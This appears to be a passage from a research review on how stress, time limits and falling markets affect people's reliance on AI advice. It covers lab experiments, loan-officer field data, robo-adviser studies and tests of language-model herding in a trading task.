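The most serious problem in testing the risk officer is that a falling market tends to put her under stress and make the tool less accurate at the same time. In the earlier example, her gain from the tool shrank from 10 points to 2 when the market fell, but either change could have been responsible. A tester can find out by varying them separately, so that some calm officers get the worse tool and some stressed officers get the better one. This makes a two-by-two design, with four combinations, plus two control groups without the tool. All the cases should be equally difficult. The table keeps the earlier figures and adds hypothetical results for the two new combinations:

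| | No tool | Tool right 85% of the time | Tool right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm officers | 70% | 80% | 73% |
| Stressed officers | 60% | 74% | 62% |

The new combinations show that stressed officers can use good advice, though a tester who saw only the earlier figures might conclude otherwise. With the better tool, stressed officers gain 14 points, more than calm officers do, because they have more mistakes for it to correct. The gain shrinks in a falling market because the forecasts get worse, which lowers calm officers' results by 7 points and stressed officers' by 12. The fund should therefore work on the forecasts first, and training officers to stay calm would not solve its main problem.

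For the comparison to be fair, calm and stressed officers must see the same right and wrong forecasts. They also need the same information about the tool's accuracy, since someone who knows a tool is failing has good reason to follow it less.

McGuire and Bernkopf ran an experiment of this kind with 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, most of them military personnel. Half went through the Trier test and half through the control version. All of them then tried to predict the next number in a sequence, with advice from two AIs that alternated every ten trials. The experimenters told them that both AIs were right about 90% of the time, but one was actually right only 60% of the time. *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, which sets out the plan for the experiment, explains that this mismatch was meant to test whether stressed people can still learn from feedback that a tool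 is worse than they expected.

The Trier test raised both cortisol and anxiety. Participants switched to the better AI's answer more often than to the worse one's, but stress did not significantly affect switching overall. Stress raised trust in both AIs, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it lowered trust. The change in trust did not come with a clear change in decisions in either experiment.

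When McGuire and Bernkopf analysed the 63 men separately, they found that stress lowered reliance on the better AI among those who did not know about the payments, but not among those who did. Higher stakes may have offset the effect of stress, but the comparison involved only 31 men, and the researchers made it after finding no overall effect. They also had fewer participants than they wanted because of the pandemic. Their measure of reliance counted every switch to the AI's answer, right or wrong, so it can't show whether stress made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

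Testers can vary any of the other conditions alongside accuracy in the same way. Rieger and Manzey (2020) varied time pressure while people searched X-rays of luggage unaided, with a highly reliable tool or with an unreliable one.

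## What time limits do to reliance

Suppose the risk officer usually spends ten minutes on a forecast and today has two. It is natural to expect that she will follow the tool more and decide worse. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, for example, began with the hypothesis that time pressure would make military personnel rely more on an AI's advice, which would in turn influence their decisions. The common form of the argument has three premises:

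1. A time limit makes people check less.
2. People who check less accept more advice.
3. People who accept more advice make worse decisions.

Experiments provide good evidence for the claim about checking and mixed evidence for the claim about acceptance. The claim that decisions get worse is often wrong when the tool is much more accurate than a hurried person working alone.

### Hurried people check less

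In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of each bag people searched by showing them only the parts of a simulated X-ray that they uncovered with the mouse. Participants looked for target items, and one group had five seconds per bag while another had ten. An automated aid that was 85% reliable helped them on half the bags. The five-second group uncovered less of the bags that contained no target. These bags are the better test of thoroughness because people can stop searching a bag once they have found something.

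Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, tracked the mouse in the same way while people searched for letters hidden in a simulated medical image. People searched less when hurried, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. The aids in both experiments were much simpler than current AI models, which can generate arguments for their answers and respond to questions about them.

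Some of the reduction is unavoidable, because nobody can uncover as much of an image in five seconds as in ten. But people also speed up more than they have to. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants took about 30 seconds per review with no time limit, but only about 20 when they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus.

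Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, saw a larger drop. Their participants solved puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, and some had a timer set to the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The timer turned red when it ran out, but nothing else happened. People who saw the AI's recommendation from the start averaged 76 seconds without a timer and 41 with one.

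These shorter times are only indirect evidence of less checking, because neither experiment recorded what people looked at. People can also keep hurrying after a time limit is removed. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After one block with timers, they kept working quickly when the timers were removed. A tester who runs calm cases after stressful ones may therefore record hurried behaviour in both and conclude that pressure has no effect.

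### Less checking does not always mean more acceptance

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes an experiment in which people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions using an aid that was sometimes wrong. They could check its advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. When more money depended on the decision, they were more likely to check and more likely to reject wrong advice. This fits the premise, but the experimenters varied the stakes rather than the checking, and higher stakes may have made people warier in other ways too.

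Experiments with time limits have given less consistent results. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a real detection program, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

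The experts' average reliance, measured by the normalised weight of advice, was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Part of this rise may come from the method, because the experts' first estimates on the countdown images were also hurried and had a larger average error (15.3 percentage points, compared with 13.6). A less accurate first estimate is worse at predicting someone's answer two weeks later, with or without advice, and the new answer will often be closer to the AI's figure simply because both tend to be near the true value. A second unaided session would have shown how much the estimates change without advice.

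Even if the whole rise in reliance is real, it may have been sensible. A person's estimate deserves less weight when made in ten seconds than when made without a time limit, so the AI's estimate deserves more.

The rise in average reliance did not bring more negative consultations, in which wrong advice moves an expert from a right estimate to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. Negative consultations made up 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. With so few cases, the true rate under the countdown could be anywhere from about half to almost double the rate without it.

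Hurried people may also change more answers simply because they make more mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether both photos showed the same person, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

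Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look. But their first answers were right 62.8% of the time after two seconds, compared with 67.6% after ten, so they disagreed with the system more often when hurried. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this gave hurried people more opportunities to switch. Those extra opportunities could account for much of the increase in switching, even if people were no more likely to follow the system when they disagreed with it.

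The system's wrong verdicts cut participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting level under the two-second limit and by 31% under the ten-second limit. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.29), and each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each limit, so it is weak evidence that shorter limits increase over-reliance. The experiment also can't show that less checking led to more acceptance, because the faces had gone by the time the verdict appeared and nobody could check it against them.

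The clearest rise in over-reliance comes from the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 316 people solved the alien puzzles either with timers throughout or with none. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. When the recommendation was on screen from the start, people's answers matched flawed recommendations 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them (p = 0.008). When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the figures were 36% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

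Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as over-reliance whenever it matched a flawed AI recommendation, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Timers made people without AI much less accurate, so some of the extra matches under time pressure may have been people's own errors. Someone in a hurry might well settle for the first acceptable medicine she finds, whether or not an AI has recommended it.

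Haduong and Smith avoided this problem by using the two ratios that count only cases of initial disagreement. They had 302 people judge 24 hotel reviews under three conditions. In the ordinary condition, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In the payment condition, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the timed condition, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some participants saw no explanation of the AI's advice, some saw the words that had influenced it, and others a written explanation from ChatGPT.

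The kind of pressure predicted the accuracy of people's final answers, which was slightly lower under the time limit, but it did not predict either ratio. Each person saw only four correct and four incorrect pieces of advice in each condition. Because people alone are right about 55% of the time on this task, each ratio was calculated from about two decisions per person, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

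Haduong and Smith suggest that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI. In the groups with explanations, however, both ratios fell. If those drops are real, hurried people accepted less good advice and more bad advice, so they were worse at telling the two apart.

The title of the paper's first version said that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions. That version tested payment without a time limit and reported that people made better use of correct advice when more money depended on their answers. But in the second of its two experiments, where people also saw explanations, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Workers whose pay depended on their answers were right 49% of the time, the same as workers on full pay and about as often as a coin toss would be. The revised version has a neutral title, which suits the data better because they support a small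 loss of accuracy under time pressure but not a general benefit from pressure.

Salatino and colleagues support their hypothesis with an experiment they describe as showing that hurried people detect fewer of an AI's errors. The experiment comes from Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles, accepting or rejecting automated advice about which one to send on each mission. They used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload with a 12-second limit than with a 25-second one. Accuracy falls when people reject good advice as well as when they accept bad advice, so the drop shows that they used the tool worse, but not necessarily that they relied on it more.

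In Salatino and colleagues' own experiment, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. The researchers reported no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked. This is weak evidence against their hypothesis, because if the AI recommends attacking in some cases and holding back in others, people can follow its advice more closely without attacking more often overall.

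Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 to 69. The four-second limit also lowered it, from 73 to 71.

### Hurry often costs less with a tool than without one

If hurried people accept more advice, their decisions should suffer only when the advice is worse than what they would have decided themselves. A time limit usually makes people's own decisions worse, so less accurate advice can still help. The table compares how much hurrying worsened people's performance with and without a tool. It includes the luggage experiments from *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), which gave people 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each X-ray.

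| Experiment | Cost of hurry without the tool | Cost of hurry with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Average error up 1.7 points | Average error up 0.5 points |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | Score down 15 points | Score down 3 points |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown after a first answer | Score down 15 points | Score down 3 points |
| Hua and colleagues, pairs of faces | Accuracy down 4.8 points | Accuracy down 2.2 points |
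| Rieger and Manzey, luggage, advice before inspection | Worse | Worse |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage, advice after inspection | Worse | No negative effect found |
| Rieger and Manzey, hidden letters | Worse | No negative effect found |

In the luggage experiments, when people saw the advice before inspecting the bag, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. When they inspected the bag first, time pressure harmed only those who worked without an aid. Salatino and colleagues cite the experiments as showing that time pressure harms performance with or without an aid, but that was true only when the advice came first.

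Results from the alien puzzles contradict the third premise most directly. When the advice was on the screen from the start, timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points, but people's scores fell only from 77 to 74. Without the AI, scores fell from 66 to 51. The AI therefore raised scores by 11 points when people had plenty of time and by 23 points when they were in a hurry.

A lower average error can still hide harm in individual decisions. In the pathology experiment, the AI reduced the average error but did not help experts put more images on the correct side of the 25% line. When experts changed sides to agree with the AI, they were right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Everyone did the AI session second, so practice may explain some of the reduction in average error.

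Rosbach and colleagues also found larger errors in negative consultations under the countdown. These estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. They conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. This would matter a great deal to a fund, because one forecast that is wrong by $10 million can do more damage than several that are wrong by $1 million. But each average comes from only 19 estimates, which varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

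### Why people with an aid did worse than the aid alone

In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In the search for hidden letters, they always did worse than the aid alone. Rieger and Manzey had reason to think time pressure might help, because earlier research suggested that people rely more on an aid when hurried. If the aid is reliable, relying on it more should bring their results up towards those of the aid.

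The face-matching experiment shows how this happens. The recognition system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs. The published counts imply that the average participant ended up with the right answer on one or two of the system's six errors, but with the wrong answer on about 12 of the 72 pairs it had judged correctly. Participants' final accuracy was 78.9%, whereas copying the system every time would have given them 92.3%.

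Participants were not only stubborn but also only slightly better than chance at telling the system's good verdicts from its bad ones. They switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and they were wrong, and about 40% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. The system was right in about nine out of ten disagreements, so by rejecting half its verdicts, participants made far more errors than they avoided.

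*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* compares people's results with those of statistical models that combine human and automated judgements. It replicates earlier findings that people use automated aids less well than is statistically ideal. A shorter time limit removes some of the evidence people need to decide which advice to reject, so it doesn't fix this problem.

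The alien puzzles were an exception. The AI alone would have scored 70 points, but people who saw its advice first scored 74 even under time limits. They had all the symptoms and rules on the screen, and the AI's explanation named an intermediate symptom they could check quickly. The AI was also much less accurate than the face recognition system, so people had more errors to correct. The comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

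### Order, timing and the chance to check

Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest that the best way to show advice to hurried people depends on how serious their mistakes would be. With timers, people were about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer, but they took 41 seconds per puzzle when they saw the advice first and 55 when they answered first. They therefore scored about 1.1 points per minute with advice first, compared with 0.8 when they answered first. Without timers, they scored about 0.6 either way. For an officer with 40 small portfolios to review before the market opens, advice first may be better. If one bad forecast could cost the fund $10 million, the higher rate of over-reliance with advice first is a good reason to make her answer first.

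The best arrangement may also depend on the person. People who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Among hurried people with this tendency, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. Those who over-relied less were about as accurate either way. Swaroop and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

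The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment by Cao and others in which people answered, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Less time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance. Less time after the advice usually reduced it, perhaps because changing an answer takes longer than keeping it. If the officer has already decided to hold, the time limit may therefore make her ignore a warning that arrives two minutes before the market closes.

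How much pressure a time limit creates depends on the task. According to Hua and colleagues, people usually match faces in five or six seconds, so they are under pressure with a two-second look but not with a ten-second one. Pathologists routinely estimate tumour cells at a glance, so ten seconds may have been only a mild limit for them. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists at work feel hurried because of the number of cases waiting, not because of a countdown on each one. A risk officer with a queue of portfolios can spend extra time on a suspicious forecast and less on others, which a fixed countdown does not allow.

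In longer tasks with a chatbot, the effect of a time limit also depends on when people can use the chatbot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they were city council members deciding whether to accept a polluting company's offer to deal with contaminated water. They had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, and either ten or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. In a pilot study without a limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o in the first third of the session, some throughout, some only in the last third and some not at all.

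Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for mistakes such as invented facts. With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the beginning averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays than those who started with it. Those who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who started without it but did little for the others.

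This resembles the result for developers, who gave AI more of their work when they had one hour instead of four. But Zhi and colleagues measured how much the chatbot helped, not whether people caught its errors. They planted no wrong advice, and in their own tests the chatbot never misrepresented a document. The scoring also favours people who list many arguments quickly, which a chatbot makes easy even for someone who has barely read the documents.

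Their participants were members of the public, so the results may not carry over to professionals who know the subject and bear the consequences. The pathologists worked under a countdown, but their tool only counted cells. The physicians in the Pakistan trial used a language model with planted errors, but all had the same 75 minutes, so the trial can't show what a shorter limit would have done.

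## Financial decisions and falling markets

Researchers have tested AI advice on bank customers, loan officers and savers, many of whom had real money at stake. Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary market conditions. It helps predict how far the risk officer will rely on a forecast when markets are calm, but a crash could make her rely on it more or less.

### Ordinary markets

People may care who gives financial advice as well as what it recommends. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a model that predicted with 73% accuracy whether personal loans would default. 27 of the bank's advisers each judged ten loans, before and after seeing the model's risk assessment. Their final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases and were about as accurate as the model's.

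The researchers then recruited customers in two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. For each of ten loans, each customer had €100, decided whether to invest it, saw advice and decided again. The loans were real, and the researchers already knew their outcomes. Some customers, chosen by lottery, received the proceeds of one of their decisions. One group received the AI's advice, and another received the advice of a banker who had worked with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second, but the researchers told them only about the banker.

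Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The two sources gave identical advice on only four loans, and for those the match rates were 79% with the banker and 68% without. Customers followed the advice about as often when they thought the banker had worked alone, so the pairing of banker and AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. An online experiment with 100 people suggested that the difference came from emotional trust in the adviser rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

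The banker's involvement raised agreement by 21 points for riskier loans and by 9 points for safer ones, though the 9-point effect could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects could also be due to chance, so the result does not establish that people want a human adviser more when they are unsure, which would matter in a crash. These customers were also risking money that the experimenters had given them.

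Following the advice usually led to a better payoff, because it was right on seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were 45% higher with the banker involved, but they calculated this on a logarithmic scale, where a near-total loss counts very heavily, so it does not mean that customers ended up with 45% more money. They also warn that customers could lose out if a banker's involvement led them to follow an unreliable AI. Similarly, if a fund sends out its forecasts under a respected analyst's name, people may rely on them more even though they are no more accurate.

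A much larger Canadian experiment found no clear effect of who gave the advice. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* asked 7,771 adults, in two waves a few months apart, to divide a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. There was no market crash between the waves. Participants received a sound or deliberately unsound suggestion from a person, an AI tool or a person using an AI tool. The researchers measured how far people departed from the suggestion by adding up the squared differences for each type of asset.

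People departed 8.9% less from suggestions that came from a person using AI than from those that came from a person alone (p = 0.037). This was not significant under the researchers' threshold of 0.0125, which they had made stricter because they were making several comparisons. People followed suggestions from AI alone about as closely as those from a person alone. The result may differ from the German one because the Canadians dealt with fictional advisers online and had no money at stake.

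In the first wave, people stayed closer to the unsound suggestions than to the sound ones. The unsound suggestions put 20% in cash, which the researchers considered far too much. But a later group given no suggestion also chose about 20%, so the unsound advice matched what people already wanted. In the second wave, both kinds of suggestion put 5% in cash, and people departed 74% less from the sound ones than from the unsound ones.

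That second result may have the same weakness. Suppose an investor the questionnaire classified as "balanced" chooses 45% shares, 35% bonds and 20% cash without reading any advice. The sound suggestion for her was 60%, 35% and 5%, and the unsound one was 20%, 75% and 5%. Her squared differences add up to 450 for the sound suggestion and 2,450 for the unsound one, so she would depart 82% less from the sound advice. To find out whether people can recognise good advice, the researchers would have to subtract how far people would have been from each suggestion without advice.

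### Loan officers

Loan officers, unlike these investors, may work with AI recommendations all day. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long, and an officer makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on each of 18,490 loans that officers had approved in 2024 with an estimate of what it would have been on the AI's terms. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's. Officers did better than the AI on 57% of the loans.

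The loan officers added more value when they had information that is hard to put into a model, such as a son's willingness to help with the interest payments. They added less during the busiest hours of the day, around national holidays, and when they had fallen behind their colleagues in loan approvals, which were displayed in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. The busy-hour drop was 0.23% of the loan amount, slightly more than the officers' average advantage of 0.21%. This drop appeared only in the second half of the year, after the company had begun to judge officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. Chen and colleagues suggest that paying closer attention to quality made mental fatigue worse.

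This is useful evidence on workload because it comes from people doing their real jobs, but it is fragile. Nobody assigned loans to busy hours at random, and the sample leaves out every application that officers rejected. The estimate of the AI's profit assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's loans, which were usually smaller, shorter and more expensive. It also assumes that a borrower with a lower credit limit would have borrowed proportionally less. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would have taken the same amount whenever the limit allowed it, the effects of busy hours and holidays became small enough to be due to chance, but the effect of falling behind colleagues remained.

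Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about each applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions than either made alone. Most experiments do not show this complementarity.

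Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and to be right, when its reasons seemed to conflict with one another. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators overrode the algorithm but made their overrides more accurate. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity rose while their criterion stayed roughly the same.

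*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar result from a major Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the algorithm's explanations. But neither experiment tested people in a hurry, who might not have time to use the explanations.

### Advice and automatic trading

A robo-adviser is software that recommends a portfolio to an investor or manages it for them. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) compared the two in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*. In their experiment, 742 people in the UK each managed an imaginary £50 portfolio for ten weeks, and 100 of them, drawn at random, were paid their portfolio's final value. One group had no help. Another received a recommendation every week but had to make the trades themselves. For the third, the software traded automatically unless they overrode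 it.

The researchers had first measured each person's attitude to risk and used it to calculate the best portfolio for that person. They then converted every portfolio into its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed payment that the investor would value as much as the uncertain outcome. The loss in the table is the certainty equivalent of the best portfolio minus that of the portfolio the person chose.

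| | No help | Recommendations | Automatic trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Weeks in which the portfolio moved closer to the best one | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Money in an asset that was never worth buying | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| People holding only the cash-like asset in the last week | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

Recommendations roughly halved the loss, and automatic trading roughly halved it again. The software's portfolio was the best one by definition, so these figures show the cost of ignoring ideal advice. A real product with imperfect forecasts would help less.

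Much of the difference between the two kinds of help came from people who did nothing. Someone who ignored a recommendation kept their old portfolio, while the automatic software carried out its own plan if it was ignored. A tester who measured only agreement would find that people with automatic trading followed the software far more closely, although many of them had not considered its advice. The risk officer's fund would face the same problem if its tool sold bonds automatically unless she objected. If she didn't object, she could have agreed with the forecast or been busy with another portfolio.

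### Falling markets

The largest gap in the evidence is that no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned both AI advice and market stress. Nobody can therefore say whether a falling market makes people follow AI advice more or less, or makes them worse at spotting bad advice. The experiments with savers and investors, including the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, all tested people in calm conditions.

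Lambrecht and colleagues came closest to testing how decision-support tools affect judgement in falling markets, though almost by accident. Every week, their computer drew one of three outcomes at random, and in one of them every risky asset lost at least 64% of its value. After a week with that outcome, people with automatic trading who logged in moved further away from the software's plan. For someone who had been following the plan exactly, the average increase corresponds to moving about 16% of their money from one asset to another. People who only received recommendations showed no clear change.

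Each week's draw was independent of the last, so a loss did not help predict the following week's result, and the best portfolio stayed the same. Overriding the software because of a loss was therefore a mistake, though it might be sensible in a real crash. Lambrecht and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the two groups' results are too close to show a real difference. The losses also may not have frightened participants, who had a week to respond and only about a one-in-seven chance of receiving any money from their portfolio.

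Real savers have also become less willing to follow advice in a falling market. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied French employee savings plans with a robo-adviser that sends recommendations and alerts that savers can ignore. Their data cover about 38,000 people from 2016 to 2021. More than 18,000 had subscribed to the robo-adviser, and the rest had shown interest but declined. Subscribers paid more attention to their savings and earned higher returns. But in an interview for the Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi reported that subscribers became significantly less likely to follow the alerts when share prices were falling.

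The alerts prompt savers to rebalance, which means restoring their planned mix of assets. After share prices fall, shares make up too little of the portfolio, so rebalancing usually means buying more. Savers may have been too frightened to buy. They may also have had good reasons to hold back, such as worry about losing their jobs in the same downturn. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using these records.

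The main study of AI and investors in a crash is about software that trades by itself. *Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) used daily records from an online investment platform where people could manage their own money, hand some of it to a robo-adviser or do both. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024), the platform was in Taiwan and the study covered the four weeks before and after 24 February 2020, when the pandemic crash began. Everyone lost money, but someone with an average portfolio of $43,208 lost $1,599 less, or about 3.7% of the portfolio, if they used the robo-adviser.

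Investors chose whether to use the software, so users may have differed from non-users. They may have been more cautious, for example, or less attached to shares they had picked themselves. The researchers therefore matched each user with non-users who had similar characteristics and portfolios before the crash. Matching removes only the differences that appear in the records, so a difference in temperament could remain.

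The advantage came from the money that the robo-adviser managed. The money that its users managed themselves did no better than other investors', which makes it less likely that they were simply better investors. The two groups had also earned similar returns in ordinary markets. The robo-adviser did better in the crash because it moved into less risky funds, while investors who managed their own money kept roughly the same level of risk.

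In the newspaper interview, Mochen Yang, one of the researchers, recommended robo-advisers for amateurs who are likely to panic when the market falls. But the investors in his study don't seem to have sold in a panic. Although they traded about as often as the software did, they lost more because they did not reduce their risk. Advice to sell might have helped them if they had taken it.

Liu and colleagues can't show whether they would have been, because the software didn't need approval for each trade. A user who was terrified on 12 March could benefit from having calmly decided in January to delegate. The risk officer doesn't have that protection, because she has to decide during the crash whether to accept the forecast, and the French savers were less likely to accept advice at that point.

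### Time pressure and price bubbles

Pressure on individual investors can also have surprising effects on the market as a whole. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, had 186 people, mostly students at the University of Amsterdam, forecast the price of an asset over about 150 rounds. No one received AI advice. Six people forecast in each market, and computerised pension funds bought or sold according to their forecasts. This made the forecasts partly self-fulfilling:

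$$p_t - p^f = \frac{1 - n_t}{1 + r}\left(\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1} - p^f\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is today's price, $p^f$ is the asset's fundamental value (what its future dividends are worth today), and $\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is the average forecast of the next round's price. The interest rate is $r$, and $n_t$ is the share of the market held by computer traders that always predict the price will return to its fundamental value. These traders have little influence until the price is far from that value. If they are inactive and the interest rate is 5%, an average forecast of 21 above fundamental value makes today's price 20 above it. Forecasters who see that rise and expect it to continue will push the price higher.

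When people had plenty of time, they tended to extrapolate trends, and bubbles formed. Under high time pressure, they used simpler rules, usually based on the last price alone. Prices then varied less and stayed closer to the fundamental value. The difference shrank over time, as bubbles became rarer in the slow markets and sometimes appeared late in the fast ones.

Time pressure doesn't always steady markets. Anufriev and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ferri and others in which people traded the asset themselves, and time pressure made prices more volatile and pushed them above the fundamental value. A test of one officer can't predict how a market will behave. In the forecasting experiment, a cruder way of thinking produced better prices because it stopped people from reinforcing one another's mistakes. An AI that gave hurried forecasters a sophisticated analysis of the trend could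 conceivably bring the bubbles back, but nobody has tested this.

### Would AI advice calm markets?

In Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a paper published by the US Federal Reserve, the authors suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. Herding, in their sense, means ignoring one's own information and copying other investors, which can drive prices away from what assets are worth. The argument that AI advice would calm markets needs three premises:

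1. Language models herd less than people do.
2. People would follow the models' advice in a panic.
3. Many people following similar models would not all buy or sell together.

Hansen and Lee provide direct evidence for the first premise. They gave four language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trading task from a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. They traded one after another, and everyone could see the earlier trades and the current price.

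In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best to follow their own signals. The models followed theirs in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the price adjusted more slowly, and the figures were 97% and 51%. The models traded the same way regardless of their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this in the first version, they traded against the crowd.

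But the models avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information. In one case, after a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, a model with a bad signal decided to buy. It reasoned that the signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so its expected value was 30. This ignores the earlier sales, which were evidence that other traders had received bad signals too. Combining the price with the signal gives an expected value of

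$$100 \times \frac{0.3 \times 0.1552}{0.3 \times 0.1552 + 0.7 \times 0.8448} \approx 7.3$$

so the model should have sold. In the second version, copying the crowd would have been the most profitable choice in more than a third of decisions, and the models never did it.

A firm that trades for profit would probably try to correct this. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The first premise is therefore true of these models without special instructions, but it may not hold for the tools that funds would use. All four models are also old by now, and their results varied. When the researchers used red for good signals and green for bad ones, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, while the more advanced Claude 3.7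 was unaffected.

The evidence for the second premise is indirect and mostly unfavourable. The French savers were less likely to follow alerts in a falling market, and participants in the trading experiment departed further from the automatic plan after large losses. Neither group used a language model, whose arguments might be more persuasive in a panic. The laboratory experiments on acute stress have not shown a clear increase or decrease in reliance.

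Nobody has tested the third premise with people who take advice from similar models, and Hansen and Lee leave it for future research. In their experiment, each trader received a separate private signal, so traders who followed their signals often made different trades. Real markets may lack this variety. If thousands of investors ask similar models about the same news, each can rely on the information in front of them and still trade in the same direction as everyone else.

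Market movements can grow larger even when each person herds less. Suppose 100 risk officers each sell on one day in five, independently of one another. About 20 will sell on a typical day, and days with more than 35 sellers will be extremely rare. If they all instead follow one model that recommends selling on one day in ten, each officer will sell half as often, but all 100 will sell on the same days.

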